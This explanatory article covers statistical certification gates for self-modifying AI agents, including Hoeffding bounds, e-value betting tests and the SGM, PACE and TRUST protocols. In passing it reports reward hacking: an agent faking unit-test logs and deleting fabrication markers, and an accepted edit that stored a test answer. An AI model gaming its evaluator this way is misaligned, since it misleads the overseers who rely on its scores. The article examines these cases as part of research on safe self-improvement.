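# Statistical certification of self-modifications: finding improvements, confirming them with finite data, and why safe self-improvement stalls

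## How a self-modifying system decides which changes to keep

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to itself, for example to its prompts, code, tools or model weights. Some changes help, some do nothing and some do harm, so the system needs a rule for choosing which to keep. Statistical certification is one family of such rules. It accepts a change only if test results meet a preset standard of evidence that the change is an improvement, with a stated chance of error. A system can only improve relative to what Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call an evaluator, which is whatever mechanism turns a piece of work into a quality score. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, their survey of this young field, covers 1,250 papers, 74% of them from 2026, and identifies the evaluator as the bottleneck in every branch.

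The most concrete case is a coding agent that edits its own harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a language model into an agent. Since a harness consists of text and code, an agent that can edit software can edit its own harness. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) went from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. Its name alludes to a theoretical design that adopts only changes it can prove useful. Both results are measured scores, which can go up without the system having improved.

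### The loop

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy-to-follow version of the loop. The model's weights and the evaluator stay fixed. In each round, the agent attempts a set of automatically graded pass/fail tasks, and the evaluation software groups the failures by shared cause. The same model then writes several small edits to its harness, each aimed at one failure pattern. For MiniMax M2.5, for instance, the edits made the agent create required output files earlier and stop unproductive loops of tool calls.

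Each edited harness then runs on a held-in set of tasks, whose failures informed the edits, and a held-out set, whose records the model never sees. An edit qualifies if the pass rate doesn't fall on either set and rises on at least one. Qualifying edits go into the harness together, and the next round starts from the result. If no edit qualifies, the harness stays the same.

On Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, MiniMax M2.5's held-out pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. Both rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark that Zhang and colleagues tried. However, the system uses the held-out scores to help decide which edits to keep, so the final held-out score is partly a result of selecting on that score.

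Other systems implement the accept step differently. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) divide the loop into four stages (diagnose, propose, validate, deploy) and compare how existing systems validate changes. Some pick the candidate with the best development score, some require zero regressions on a validation set, and one uses a language model to reject edits that seem task-specific.

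The version now in use is the incumbent, the version a proposed modification would produce is the candidate, and the rule that accepts or rejects the candidate is the gate. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, revised September 2026, first titled *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*) denotes the incumbent at step k by A_k. The candidate becomes A_(k+1) if the gate accepts it; otherwise A_(k+1) is the same as A_k. Whichever version survives handles the next tasks and generates the next modifications, so a mistake at the gate can affect all later tasks and modifications.

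### True gain and measured gain

What should the gate be trying to find out? Take a reward between 0 and 1 for each attempt at a task. Language models give different answers on different runs, so let V(A, t) be the average reward of system A on task t over all the runs it might make. The expected reward J(A) is then the average of V(A, t) over the task distribution, the probability distribution from which the tasks that matter come. A candidate's true gain is

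J(candidate) − J(incumbent).

Nobody observes this number, so a gate uses the measured gain, which is the difference in average score on a finite sample of tasks with one or a few rollouts (complete runs) on each.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two reasons why measured and true values differ. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Data noise comes from having drawn these questions instead of other, equally good ones, and it is easy to forget because rerunning the same test never reveals it. Wang's example is a test of 100 true/false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if both models are perfectly deterministic, the choice of questions gives the number correct a standard deviation of about 5, so a lead of 2 doesn't show that the second model is better.

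Repeated rollouts therefore reduce variance only up to a point. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case with pass/fail scores and questions whose chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Prediction noise, the variation between reruns of the same question, accounts for two thirds of the variance. Unlimited reruns would remove it, but only more questions would reduce the remaining third. The questions should also be independent. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent.

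These methods all assume that a higher score reflects a real improvement. Sakana AI documented cases in which its agent faked a log of unit tests that had never run, and others in which the agent removed the markers used to detect such fabrication. No amount of sampling would expose such a gain, because the score really did rise. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want grading scripts kept in read-only storage, where the agent can't change them.

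### Pairing, intervals and a worked example

The cheapest way to get a sharper comparison is to run the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and look at the difference task by task. This is paired evaluation. Wang compares it to exams: if one student scored 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's exam may simply have been easier, whereas the same gap on the same exam is more telling. In symbols, for per-task scores a and b,

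Var(b − a) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b),

so pairing helps whenever the two systems find the same tasks hard. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest difference between two typical models that reaches conventional significance at 11 points without pairing. Pairing alone brings it down to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated answers to between 2 and 4. An incumbent and a candidate that differ by a single edit should be more alike than two typical models, which ought to make pairing more valuable still.

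A confidence interval turns the remaining noise into a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is an approximation for large samples. Work on gates with guarantees often uses Hoeffding's inequality instead, which holds at any sample size and needs only independent observations within known limits. For n per-task differences between −1 and 1,

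P(|measured gain − true gain| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(2 ln(40)/n). With 400 tasks, the radius is about 0.136, or 13.6 points. If a candidate beats the incumbent by 5 points on those tasks, the interval for its true gain runs from −8.6 to +18.6 points, so the change could be a large improvement or do substantial harm. Because the radius shrinks with the square root of n, reducing it to 5 points takes about 2,950 tasks.

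Hoeffding's bound can be too pessimistic, since it allows for the worst case in which the two systems disagree on every task. Suppose the candidate alone succeeds on 60 of the 400 tasks, the incumbent alone on 40, and they tie on the other 300. The textbook interval for the same 5-point gain then runs from 0.1 to 9.9 points and just excludes zero. With 110 wins and 90 losses, it runs from −1.9 to 11.9 and includes zero. The same measured gain can therefore be borderline evidence or hardly any, depending on how often the two systems disagree. Cai and colleagues discuss a compromise, the empirical-Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance and still holds at finite sample sizes. In the 60–40 case its radius is about 12.5 points, barely better than Hoeffding's, so at these sample sizes a firm guarantee from either bound requires a much wider interval than the textbook one.

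### Two kinds of error

A gate makes an error when it adopts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent (a false acceptance) or rejects one that is better (a missed improvement). *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counts adopting a change with exactly zero gain as a false acceptance, so the term covers useless changes as well as harmful ones.

A gate that rejects every change makes no false acceptances, but it also prevents any improvement. Wu and colleagues included this rule in an experiment where a program chooses among seven settings of a numerical integration routine, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. At the looser of two error tolerances, rejecting everything left the program solving 47.22% of its tasks, the same as at the start. A statistical gate also made no observed false acceptances and reached 77.66%. A third rule accepted any change that looked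 better on eight test pairs. It made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of its runs, yet still finished at 75.82%. With only seven settings, a later proposal can probably undo most bad changes, but a system that rewrites its own code may not recover so easily.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) shows what happens when edits to a language model's prompt are accepted too easily. Small Qwen2.5 models solved grade-school mathematics problems while a separate language model suggested one edit to their prompt per round. A "greedy" gate kept any edit that raised the score on a reused set of 40 problems. Although no large improvement was available, this gate accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them showed no gain on a separate set of 120 problems. Under the greedy gate, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest lost none. The experiment is small (three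 random seeds, one model family), and the audit on 120 problems is also noisy, but the gap between the greedy gate and the statistical gates is too large for these limitations to explain.

The cost of caution shows up in the same work. When ZayxShawn planted an improvement worth about 18 points, the statistical gate captured 14 points with no false acceptances, while the greedy gate captured all 18 and 17% of the edits it accepted were false. For a given test and a given amount of data, guarding more strictly against one error means committing more of the other. More data reduces both, at a price that Wu and colleagues write down for a Hoeffding-based gate. If the true gain is μ, the permitted chance of false acceptance is α and the permitted chance of a miss is β, it suffices to have

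n > (2/μ²) (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the test needs about 7,200 tasks to confirm a true gain of 5 points, and a quarter as many for a 10-point gain. Better tests can use fewer, but all of them need many tasks to confirm a small gain.

### Stopping early with e-values

Stopping as soon as the answer is clear would save a lot of evaluation, but an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow it. Its 5% error rate applies to one look at a sample size chosen in advance. A gate that checks after every task and accepts the first time the interval clears zero has many chances to accept a change by luck.

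E-values get around the problem, and they are easiest to understand as winnings in a betting game. In ZayxShawn's version, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the candidate is better. Tasks on which both systems succeed or both fail don't count. On each remaining task, the gambler stakes half of the current wealth, which is multiplied by 1.5 if the candidate wins and by 0.5 if the incumbent wins. If the candidate is no better, the game is fair or worse, and average wealth never rises above 1. This makes the gambler's wealth an e-value, which is any nonnegative measure of evidence whose expectation is at most 1 if the candidate is no better. The gate accepts the candidate when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. That takes eight straight wins, or ten wins if there is one loss along the way.

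It is safe to watch the wealth continuously because a useless candidate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the gate looks. This follows from the optional stopping theorem, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) sets out for bets of this kind. The theorem implies that when the candidate is useless, no rule for when to quit can raise the expected wealth above 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, a gambler who quit on reaching it would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which the theorem rules out. The 5% bound is an instance of Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville called the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). Wealth is also meaningful when it falls short of the target. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) gives the example of someone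 who stops at 16, for whatever reason, and still has reasonable evidence.

The size of the bet affects how many real improvements are accepted. Betting half the wealth each time tends to shrink it unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the systems disagree. The earlier candidate, with 60 wins and 40 losses, would end with a wealth of about 0.03. Betting a fifth each time would leave it with about 7.5, still short of 20. Wu and colleagues divide the initial stake among several betting fractions chosen in advance, which keeps the guarantee without relying on a single guess.

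The guarantee has two limits that matter for a system that modifies itself repeatedly. It covers one candidate at a time, so a gate with α = 0.05 that tests 100 useless candidates may accept up to five of them on average. It also holds only if the test tasks did not already shape the candidate. ZayxShawn reuses the same tasks across rounds and treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question, while Wu and colleagues require fresh draws after the candidate is frozen.

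### Where researchers part ways

Little of the statistics so far is disputed, but there are three main disagreements about what happens when the loop runs for a long time.

Because reward cannot exceed 1, a candidate can improve on the incumbent's performance, J(incumbent), by at most 1 − J(incumbent), so the room for improvement shrinks as the system gets better. This limit does not determine how often the system will come up with a worthwhile modification, a probability that Cai and colleagues call reachability.

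Generating more candidates per round might also lead to progress, but it leaves less of the limited evaluation data for each one. With a budget of 4,000 paired comparisons, ten candidates get 400 tasks each and a Hoeffding radius of 13.6 points, while forty get 100 tasks each and a radius of 27.2. These radii don't yet include a correction for the greater chance that a candidate in a larger pool wins by luck. The second question is whether the larger pool is worth it.

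A certificate doesn't establish whether a gain will last, because it only compares a candidate with the incumbent on current tasks. It doesn't cover the modifications that the new version will go on to generate. Sakana AI found that some of the versions leading to its best agent scored worse than their parents.

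## The case for replacing proof with a statistical test

The strictest kind of gate accepts a modification only after proving that it helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part works on the machine's tasks, and the other searches for a rewrite of the program and a proof that switching to it now would bring higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Utility could be, for example, the expected reward over the machine's remaining life. As soon as the search succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

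This condition is strong because the alternative to switching now is to keep searching, which might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is worth more has to take those later rewrites into account, so Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, given the utility function and consistent axioms. The proof also covers the change's effect on all later self-modifications, since these affect future reward too. A test that compares two versions on current tasks provides neither guarantee.

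### Why the proofs are hard to get

A Gödel machine reasons from axioms about its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its rewards. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any such system, if consistent, leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited computing power the machine must skip improvements whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because people couldn't prove the value of those improvements either. Some proofs should also be easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher will save more time than it takes to make the change if the machine runs long enough, whatever the exact utility of the change.

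Learning systems are a harder case. Wu and colleagues call formal proofs of improvement unattainable in random, high-dimensional settings. But randomness alone doesn't prevent proof. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber points out that a Gödel machine can start with the axioms of probability and prove theorems about expected reward, as researchers do.

The bigger difficulty is the lack of usable premises that connect a change to its effect on reward. Suppose an edit adds a sentence telling a coding agent to create its output files earlier. A proof that the edit helps would have to derive the language model's behaviour with and without that sentence from billions of weights, then average the results over a formally described distribution of software tasks. Developers have only a sample of tasks, not a formal description of the distribution.

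Search time is also a problem. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher tries proof-writing programs and gives each a share of time that depends on its length. It needs at most a constant factor more time than the fastest suitable program, but if that program has 20 instructions, each drawn from a set of 16, the constant is 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴.

If proof is unavailable, the system could judge its own changes. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models from 2024 and 2025 do this. Each model rewrote its own system prompt (its standing instructions), tried the new version in test conversations, and then kept it, revised it or declared itself finished. In the runs where the models had to create a better version of themselves, they produced 631 commit rationales, evaluation notes and declarations that they were done. Stroganov searched these texts and found no sign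 that a model regarded its own evaluation as noisy. No model reran a test to check whether the result would repeat.

Stroganov then audited a sample of the changes by regenerating answers under the old and new prompts and asking a blind judge to choose between them. A preference counted only if the judge chose the same answer after the order was swapped. GPT-4o had kept 243 of the 252 drafts it wrote across all its runs, but the judge found no reliable difference in any of its 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1's new prompts won three comparisons and lost eight, while Claude Opus 4.5's won seven and lost one. The audit is small, each model served as its own judge, and nobody had asked the models to use statistics. Newer models may do so unprompted, but a test that runs outside the model does not depend on that.

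### Earlier statistical substitutes

Statistical gates are older than language models. Around 1990, planning programs could learn rules about which options to try first, but finding and applying a rule sometimes took more time than it saved. Researchers called this the utility problem. Gratch and DeJong (1992) proposed a probabilistic solution called *COMPOSER*, a hill-climbing program that used sample problems to estimate whether a change in its rules would raise expected utility.

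The same year, Greiner and Jurisica's *A Statistical Approach to Solving the EBL Utility Problem* (1992) used a statistical test to decide whether each proposed transformation would improve on the original system. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting system's performance was within ε of a local optimum, meaning that no single available transformation would improve it by much more. Greiner's *PALO* (1996) generalised the method to improving a system's efficiency, accuracy or completeness. His *Learning Effective Performance Systems* lists applications including ordering the rules in a rule base and choosing landmarks for robot navigation.

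Greiner's method guarantees something about where the search ends up, which the newer gates don't. That guarantee makes sense only if there is a definite set of neighbouring systems to compare, and there is no obvious set when a language model can write any edit.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the method checks that a new policy's return exceeds a lower bound set by the user. It estimates the return from data recorded under earlier policies, so nobody has to deploy an untested policy to evaluate it. This requires that the environment stay the same and that the old data cover the actions the new policy would take. The method allows repeated updates, but a guarantee for each update doesn't by itself limit the chance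 of an error somewhere in a long series.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Limiting that chance is the purpose of Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM). The September 2026 revision of their work sets out a protocol that runs roughly as follows:

1. The system screens proposals on development data, in any way it likes, and picks a candidate worth confirming.
2. It freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
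3. It reserves an error level α_k for this confirmation, the k-th one it has opened. It gets none of this back if the candidate fails.
4. It draws fresh evaluation data and compares the two versions on them.
5. If the evidence meets the standard for α_k, it commits the candidate as the new incumbent. Otherwise it retains the old one.

Keeping the incumbent means only that the evidence for the candidate was insufficient, not that the candidate is worse. Proposals that fail screening use none of the error budget, because only opened confirmations count against it.

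The guarantee concerns the whole run. Call it F_k when the k-th candidate is no better than the incumbent and the gate accepts it anyway. The test has to satisfy one condition: whatever happened before attempt k, a candidate with a true gain of zero or less passes with probability at most α_k. Then P(F_k) ≤ α_k. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

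P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ P(F_1) + P(F_2) + … ≤ α_1 + α_2 + … ≤ δ,

provided that the levels add up to no more than the error budget δ. A schedule that achieves this for any number of attempts is

α_k = δ/[k(k+1)] = δ [1/k − 1/(k+1)].

The sum of the first K levels telescopes to δ[1 − 1/(K+1)], which is always below δ. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

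The attempts don't have to be independent, which is essential for a self-modifying system, where the seventh candidate may exist only because the third one passed. The union bound holds however the events depend on each other, and the condition on the test already takes the history as given. If the objective also stays fixed and the system installs exactly what it tested, then with probability at least 1 − δ the incumbent's expected reward never falls during the run.

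For the test itself, the system can use the betting e-value described earlier. If X_i is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on the i-th task and λ is the fraction of wealth at stake, the wealth after n tasks is

E_n = (1 + λX_1)(1 + λX_2) … (1 + λX_n),

and the threshold for acceptance is 1/α_k. Under the schedule above with δ = 0.05, that is 40 at the first attempt and 2,200 at the tenth. On pass/fail tasks with λ = 0.2, a candidate would need 21 straight wins to pass at the first attempt and 43 at the tenth.

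Wealth has to start again from 1 for each candidate. The October 2025 version of SGM carried it over between candidates, which breaks the guarantee. After a very good candidate had raised wealth far above the threshold, the gate could accept a useless successor almost immediately.

Few developers have an endless supply of new graded tasks, but Wu and colleagues show that the fresh data can be new random draws from a fixed pool, as long as the system freezes the candidate before making the draws. This holds even if the same task comes up in several attempts and earlier results on it influenced the candidate. However, the certificate applies only to the average gain on the pool. With enough feedback, a system could learn the pool's peculiarities and improve on it without improving elsewhere.

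The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the gate will ever accept anything, since a gate that rejects every candidate satisfies it. It doesn't guarantee that the final version is the best one within reach, or even the best one tested. It limits the probability of a false acceptance, but not how much damage one could do. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a gate of this kind accepts only finitely many candidates even if it runs forever.

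### What a certificate costs

The sample-size formula given earlier comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality twice. A gate with error level α can accept when the measured gain over n paired comparisons exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n), because a useless candidate exceeds this threshold with probability at most α. If the true gain is μ, the measured gain falls short of it by more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n) with probability at most β. So when μ is larger than the sum of these two quantities, the gate accepts with probability at least 1 − β. Solving that condition for n gives the formula.

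To detect a gain of 5 points with 80% power, the test requires about 7,200 pairs at α = 0.05. At the tenth attempt, where α = 0.05/110, √ln(1/α) rises from 1.73 to 2.77, and the test requires about 13,100 pairs. Making the error level 110 times stricter therefore less than doubles the number of pairs, although a system that can't collect the extra pairs will miss more improvements at later attempts.

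The starting figure of 7,200 pairs is the more serious obstacle for most agents. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks, so collecting that many pairs would require running both versions through the whole benchmark more than 14 times.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues' clearest comparison is the numerical integration experiment described earlier. Its tasks are 36 integrals with known answers, so the experimenters knew the true quality of every setting and could count false acceptances exactly.

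At the looser error tolerance, 10⁻³, 76.5% of screening-only runs had a false acceptance, and every one of those runs accepted at least one harmful change. SGM made no errors, so the upper end of a 95% interval for its error rate is about 0.19%. It used about 8.9 times as many paired evaluations as screening alone and ended 1.84 points higher. At the stricter tolerance, 10⁻⁴, screening alone also made no errors and reached the same final score as SGM with less than a third of the evaluations.

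So careful confirmation can be worth the extra evaluations when screening is unreliable. But the experiment doesn't support sharing one error budget across the run. Wu and colleagues also tried per-test confirmation, which gives every screened candidate its own 5% error level. Like the shared budget, it had no observed false acceptances at 10⁻³, and it finished slightly higher (77.68% against 77.66%) with fewer evaluations.

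In a second set of simulations, the candidates were a random mix of helpful, useless and harmful changes, again over 40 rounds. Between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs with per-test confirmation contained a false acceptance, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% of SGM's runs. Almost all of the difference came from changes with exactly zero effect. SGM also accepted fewer useful changes. In one setting it averaged 5.03 per run and used 7,135 pairs, while per-test confirmation averaged 5.36 and used 5,960. Where the best available changes were smaller, SGM accepted 0.32 per run, compared with 1.30 for per-test confirmation, although the fixed bet of 20% is also poorly suited to such small gains.

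In these simulations, the shared budget mostly blocked harmless changes, and it also blocked some that would have helped. A shared budget makes more sense in much longer runs, where the chance of at least one error under per-test confirmation can keep growing, or when a single bad change would be very hard to undo.

Wu and colleagues also ran the protocol on a neural network. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories of images, then made three copies and trained each further at a different learning rate. They ran the confirmation test on the copy that did best on the development data, comparing it with the original on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. The copy corrected the original's mistake on 3,941 draws and made a new mistake on 954. The gate accepted this gain of 11.9 percentage points, and a separate audit measured a gain of 12.0.

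The certificate shows that the new network is better than the old one, but not that the new learning rate caused the whole gain. The copy that kept the old learning rate also improved in the audit, by 3.4 points, because it trained longer.

The second attempt started from the accepted network. The new candidate was 0.43 points ahead on the development data, but in confirmation it had 401 wins and 405 losses, so the gate kept the incumbent. The test had enough data to usually detect a true gain of 0.43 points, since about 440 wins in the 806 disagreements would have been enough to accept the candidate. In the audit the candidate was ahead by only 0.04 points. Confirmation took about half a minute of computation per attempt, compared with roughly four hours for all the training. Two attempts are too few to show whether the error guarantee holds over a long run, and per-test confirmation would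 have led to the same two decisions.

This short run provides most of the evidence from actual learning, because the 2026 revision no longer counts the learning runs in the October 2025 version as certified. The earlier version reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, from 30 pairs of training runs. According to the revision, that figure came from a different baseline comparison, and the matched pairs show a gain of 1.5 points. The published bounds also don't support the modifications accepted on CIFAR-10 and LunarLander, a simulated landing task.

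The small sample sizes should have raised doubts about certifying gains of a few points. If the paired differences can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality with 30 pairs requires a measured gain of about 45 points at the 5% level. Certifying a gain of a few points from so few training runs would take a much sharper test or a good reason to assume the differences fall in a narrower range.

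### Guarding one candidate or the whole run

PACE, ZayxShawn's gate for prompt edits, limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate separately. If 40 useless candidates each had a full 5% chance of passing independently, the chance of accepting at least one would be 87%. SGM would keep that chance below 5% across all 40.

ZayxShawn considered a correction across rounds and decided against it. In the test, the agent's prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by about 57 points. PACE found this improvement at every error level from 1% to 10% and with 20 to 80 test problems. A version that adjusted for the whole stream of tests missed it completely at the 1% level. This is a fair objection to this particular correction, but the experiment doesn't show how either approach handles gains much smaller than 57 points.

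PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations than a greedy gate that ran every candidate on all 40 problems, because it stopped early. This is consistent with SGM needing nine times as many evaluations as its baseline, since that baseline was a screen that looked at only eight pairs. PACE saves further by reusing its problem set, but even if it drew fresh random samples from that set, a certificate would cover only the gain on those 40 problems.

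Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built SGM's approach into a larger system called SEA. The language model at its core stays fixed while ten algorithms adjust the instructions, search and harness around it. One of them is a gate for harness edits, which spends a shared error budget according to

α_k = δ/[3.39 k ln²(k+1)].

This schedule, like the one in SGM's revision, needs no limit on the number of attempts. The gate also requires stronger evidence when an edit shifts the distribution of rewards, because a new version of an agent can change the data it later encounters. However, the gate accepts a candidate if the lower bound on its gain is above a small negative tolerance, so small losses can get through. Wu and colleagues warn that repeated small losses can add up. Sengupta acknowledges that the individual statistical tools have published proofs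 but their combination in SEA does not.

SEA's experiments provide little evidence about whether certified edits help. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the run with only this gate switched on accepted no edits. It still solved 36 tasks, the most of any configuration, while a control run with what Sengupta describes as the same configuration solved 29. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance, but SEA also retains good patches produced by rejected harnesses, which could have contributed. This seven-task difference is larger than the five-task gain Sengupta reports for the full system over the control.

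The full system ran with the harness gate switched off because a round of gated testing took about 90 minutes, while the other scheduled components took about 7 combined. When the gate did run, it accepted nothing, which isn't surprising. Even if it had used all 52 tasks for a single comparison at the 5% level, it would have needed a measured lead of about 34 points under Hoeffding's inequality.

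## The case for limiting the share of bad updates instead of forbidding any

In Sengupta's test, a gate with a shared error budget accepted no updates, which avoided false acceptances but also prevented any progress. One objection to such budgets is that they limit the probability of even one false acceptance, so a run with 19 good updates and one slightly harmful one counts as a failure, just like a run in which every accepted update did damage. If the system can repair a bad update in a later round, it may be better to tolerate a few bad updates in order to accept more good ones.

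In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the expected proportion of false findings among all findings. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies this idea to agents that edit their own harness. Its gate is called TRUST, for Trustworthy Recursive Updates with Statistical Testing.

### What counts as a bad update

TRUST doesn't ask for evidence that a candidate is better. If Δ_t is the candidate's true gain in round t, the null hypothesis is

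Δ_t ≤ −ε,

where ε is the smallest loss that counts as unacceptable. The main experiments use ε = 0.10, so the gate accepts a candidate once the evidence against a loss of 10 points or more is strong enough.

This is a noninferiority test, which comes from drug trials. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) gives the example of a tuberculosis drug with a simpler dosing schedule. Doctors might accept a slightly less effective drug in return for the convenience, so the trial only has to show that the new drug is not unacceptably worse. A harness edit that lowers the score usually brings no other benefit in return. Gao and colleagues add the tolerance mainly because it makes useful updates easier to accept.

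The quantity that TRUST limits is the false evolution rate,

FER = E[F / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of accepted updates in the run and F is the number of those that lose at least ε. With a limit of q = 0.30, at most 30% of accepted updates are unacceptable on average over possible runs, though a particular run can do worse. If every candidate is unacceptable, a single acceptance makes the proportion 100%, so the false evolution rate equals the probability of any false acceptance. The criterion is therefore more lenient than a familywise one only when the gate also accepts some tolerable updates.

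### Earning a larger allowance

TRUST starts with an error budget of q and spends part of it each round. If B_t is the remaining budget, ρ_t the fraction to spend and R_(t−1) the number of updates accepted so far, the error level for the round is

α_t = ρ_t B_t (R_(t−1) + 1),

up to a fixed maximum. The gate accepts when an e-value reaches 1/α_t. The round costs α_t/(R_(t−1) + 1) of the budget, whatever the outcome.

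If q = 0.30 is divided equally over 30 rounds, each round's portion is 0.01. The error level α_t is 1% until the first acceptance, 2% after one acceptance and 5% after four. It can rise while the portion stays the same because a mistake adds less to the proportion of unacceptable updates when more updates have been accepted. An unacceptable update that passes in round t is one of at least R_(t−1) + 1 accepted updates by the end, so it adds at most 1/(R_(t−1) + 1) to the final proportion. It passes with probability at most α_t, so its expected contribution is at most α_t/(R_(t−1) + 1), which is the round's portion. The portions add up to at most q, so FER ≤ q.

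Before validation, a language model rates the proposed edit on criteria such as safety and likely generalisation, and the rating raises or lowers the default share of the remaining budget spent on that edit. Inaccurate ratings can waste budget but can't invalidate the guarantee, because the gate fixes the level before any results are available and never exceeds the budget. On one benchmark, the final score was 44.91% with the language model and 43.78% without it. Both figures have standard errors above one point, so the benefit is uncertain.

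### The assumption about reused tasks

Each round draws up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200, and the proposer learns from earlier results on that pool. Candidates can therefore look better on reused tasks than they really are. TRUST compensates by making the test harder to pass. It rescales each score difference D to Y = (1 + D)/2, so that a 10-point loss corresponds to a break-even point of 0.45 for the average Y. It then raises the break-even point by ζβ, where ζ is the probability that the next task has appeared before and β is the strength of the correction. At the main setting of β = 0.01, full reuse raises the break-even point to 0.46, or an 8-point loss.

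The guarantee assumes that an unacceptable candidate has an average Y of at most 0.45 + β on reused tasks. This means that reuse can make a candidate with a true loss of 10 points look at most 2 points better than it is. After ten full rounds, about 89% of the pool has been used at least once, so the assumption soon matters for almost every draw.

Gao and colleagues don't estimate β from data, and one of their experiments shows how large the bias can get. A greedy gate reused the same 20 tasks for both proposing and testing edits. By the tenth round, scores had risen 24.44 points on those tasks but fallen 2.15 points on new ones. One accepted edit stored a test question with its correct answer. Gao and colleagues designed this experiment to study overfitting, so the bias should be smaller in normal use, but there is no particular reason to expect it to stay under 2 points.

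### Results on three benchmarks

The main experiments ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash on DROP, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles) and APPS (programming problems). Each gate ran for 30 rounds with five random seeds, with results measured on 300 separate tasks. The table gives averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model. Maximum drawdown is the largest drop from an earlier score to a later one.

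| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that didn't improve | Improving candidates accepted | Maximum drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.64 | 45.59% | 50.6% | 4.963 |
| PACE | 22.40 | 1.11% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Bernstein bound | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| SGM, Hoeffding bound | 2.77 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14.3% | 0.047 |

The share of non-improving updates includes ties and losses of any size, so it is a stricter measure than the false evolution rate that the theorem limits. The reported standard errors imply that TRUST's 2.78% comes from two of its 30 runs and PACE's 1.11% comes from one.

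TRUST finished ahead of ZayxShawn's PACE in all six combinations. It beat the greedy gate by only 1.2 points on average and trailed it in two combinations. As in the earlier numerical integration experiment, accepting many useless changes did surprisingly little harm to the final score, although the greedy gate had larger setbacks along the way.

The starting harnesses also contained deliberate faults. The HotpotQA harness included an instruction to answer with the first title that appeared. Repairing such a fault produces a large gain, which a gate can detect with 40 tasks. A mature agent, whose remaining improvements may each add a point or two, would be a much harder test.

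### Are familywise guarantees the problem?

The two SGM gates, which limit the chance of any false acceptance over the whole run, accepted three updates between them in 60 runs. The error levels can't explain the early rejections, although Gao and colleagues take the result as evidence that familywise control is too conservative. With a total error budget of 50%, the gates used a 12.5% level in the first round and stayed above 1% until round 12, while TRUST's default level before its first acceptance is 1%.

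The bigger problem with the Hoeffding gate was its reliance on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a measured gain of about 32 points with 40 tasks and a 12.5% level, rising to 52 points by round 30. Wu and colleagues used a sharper betting test in their own numerical experiments.

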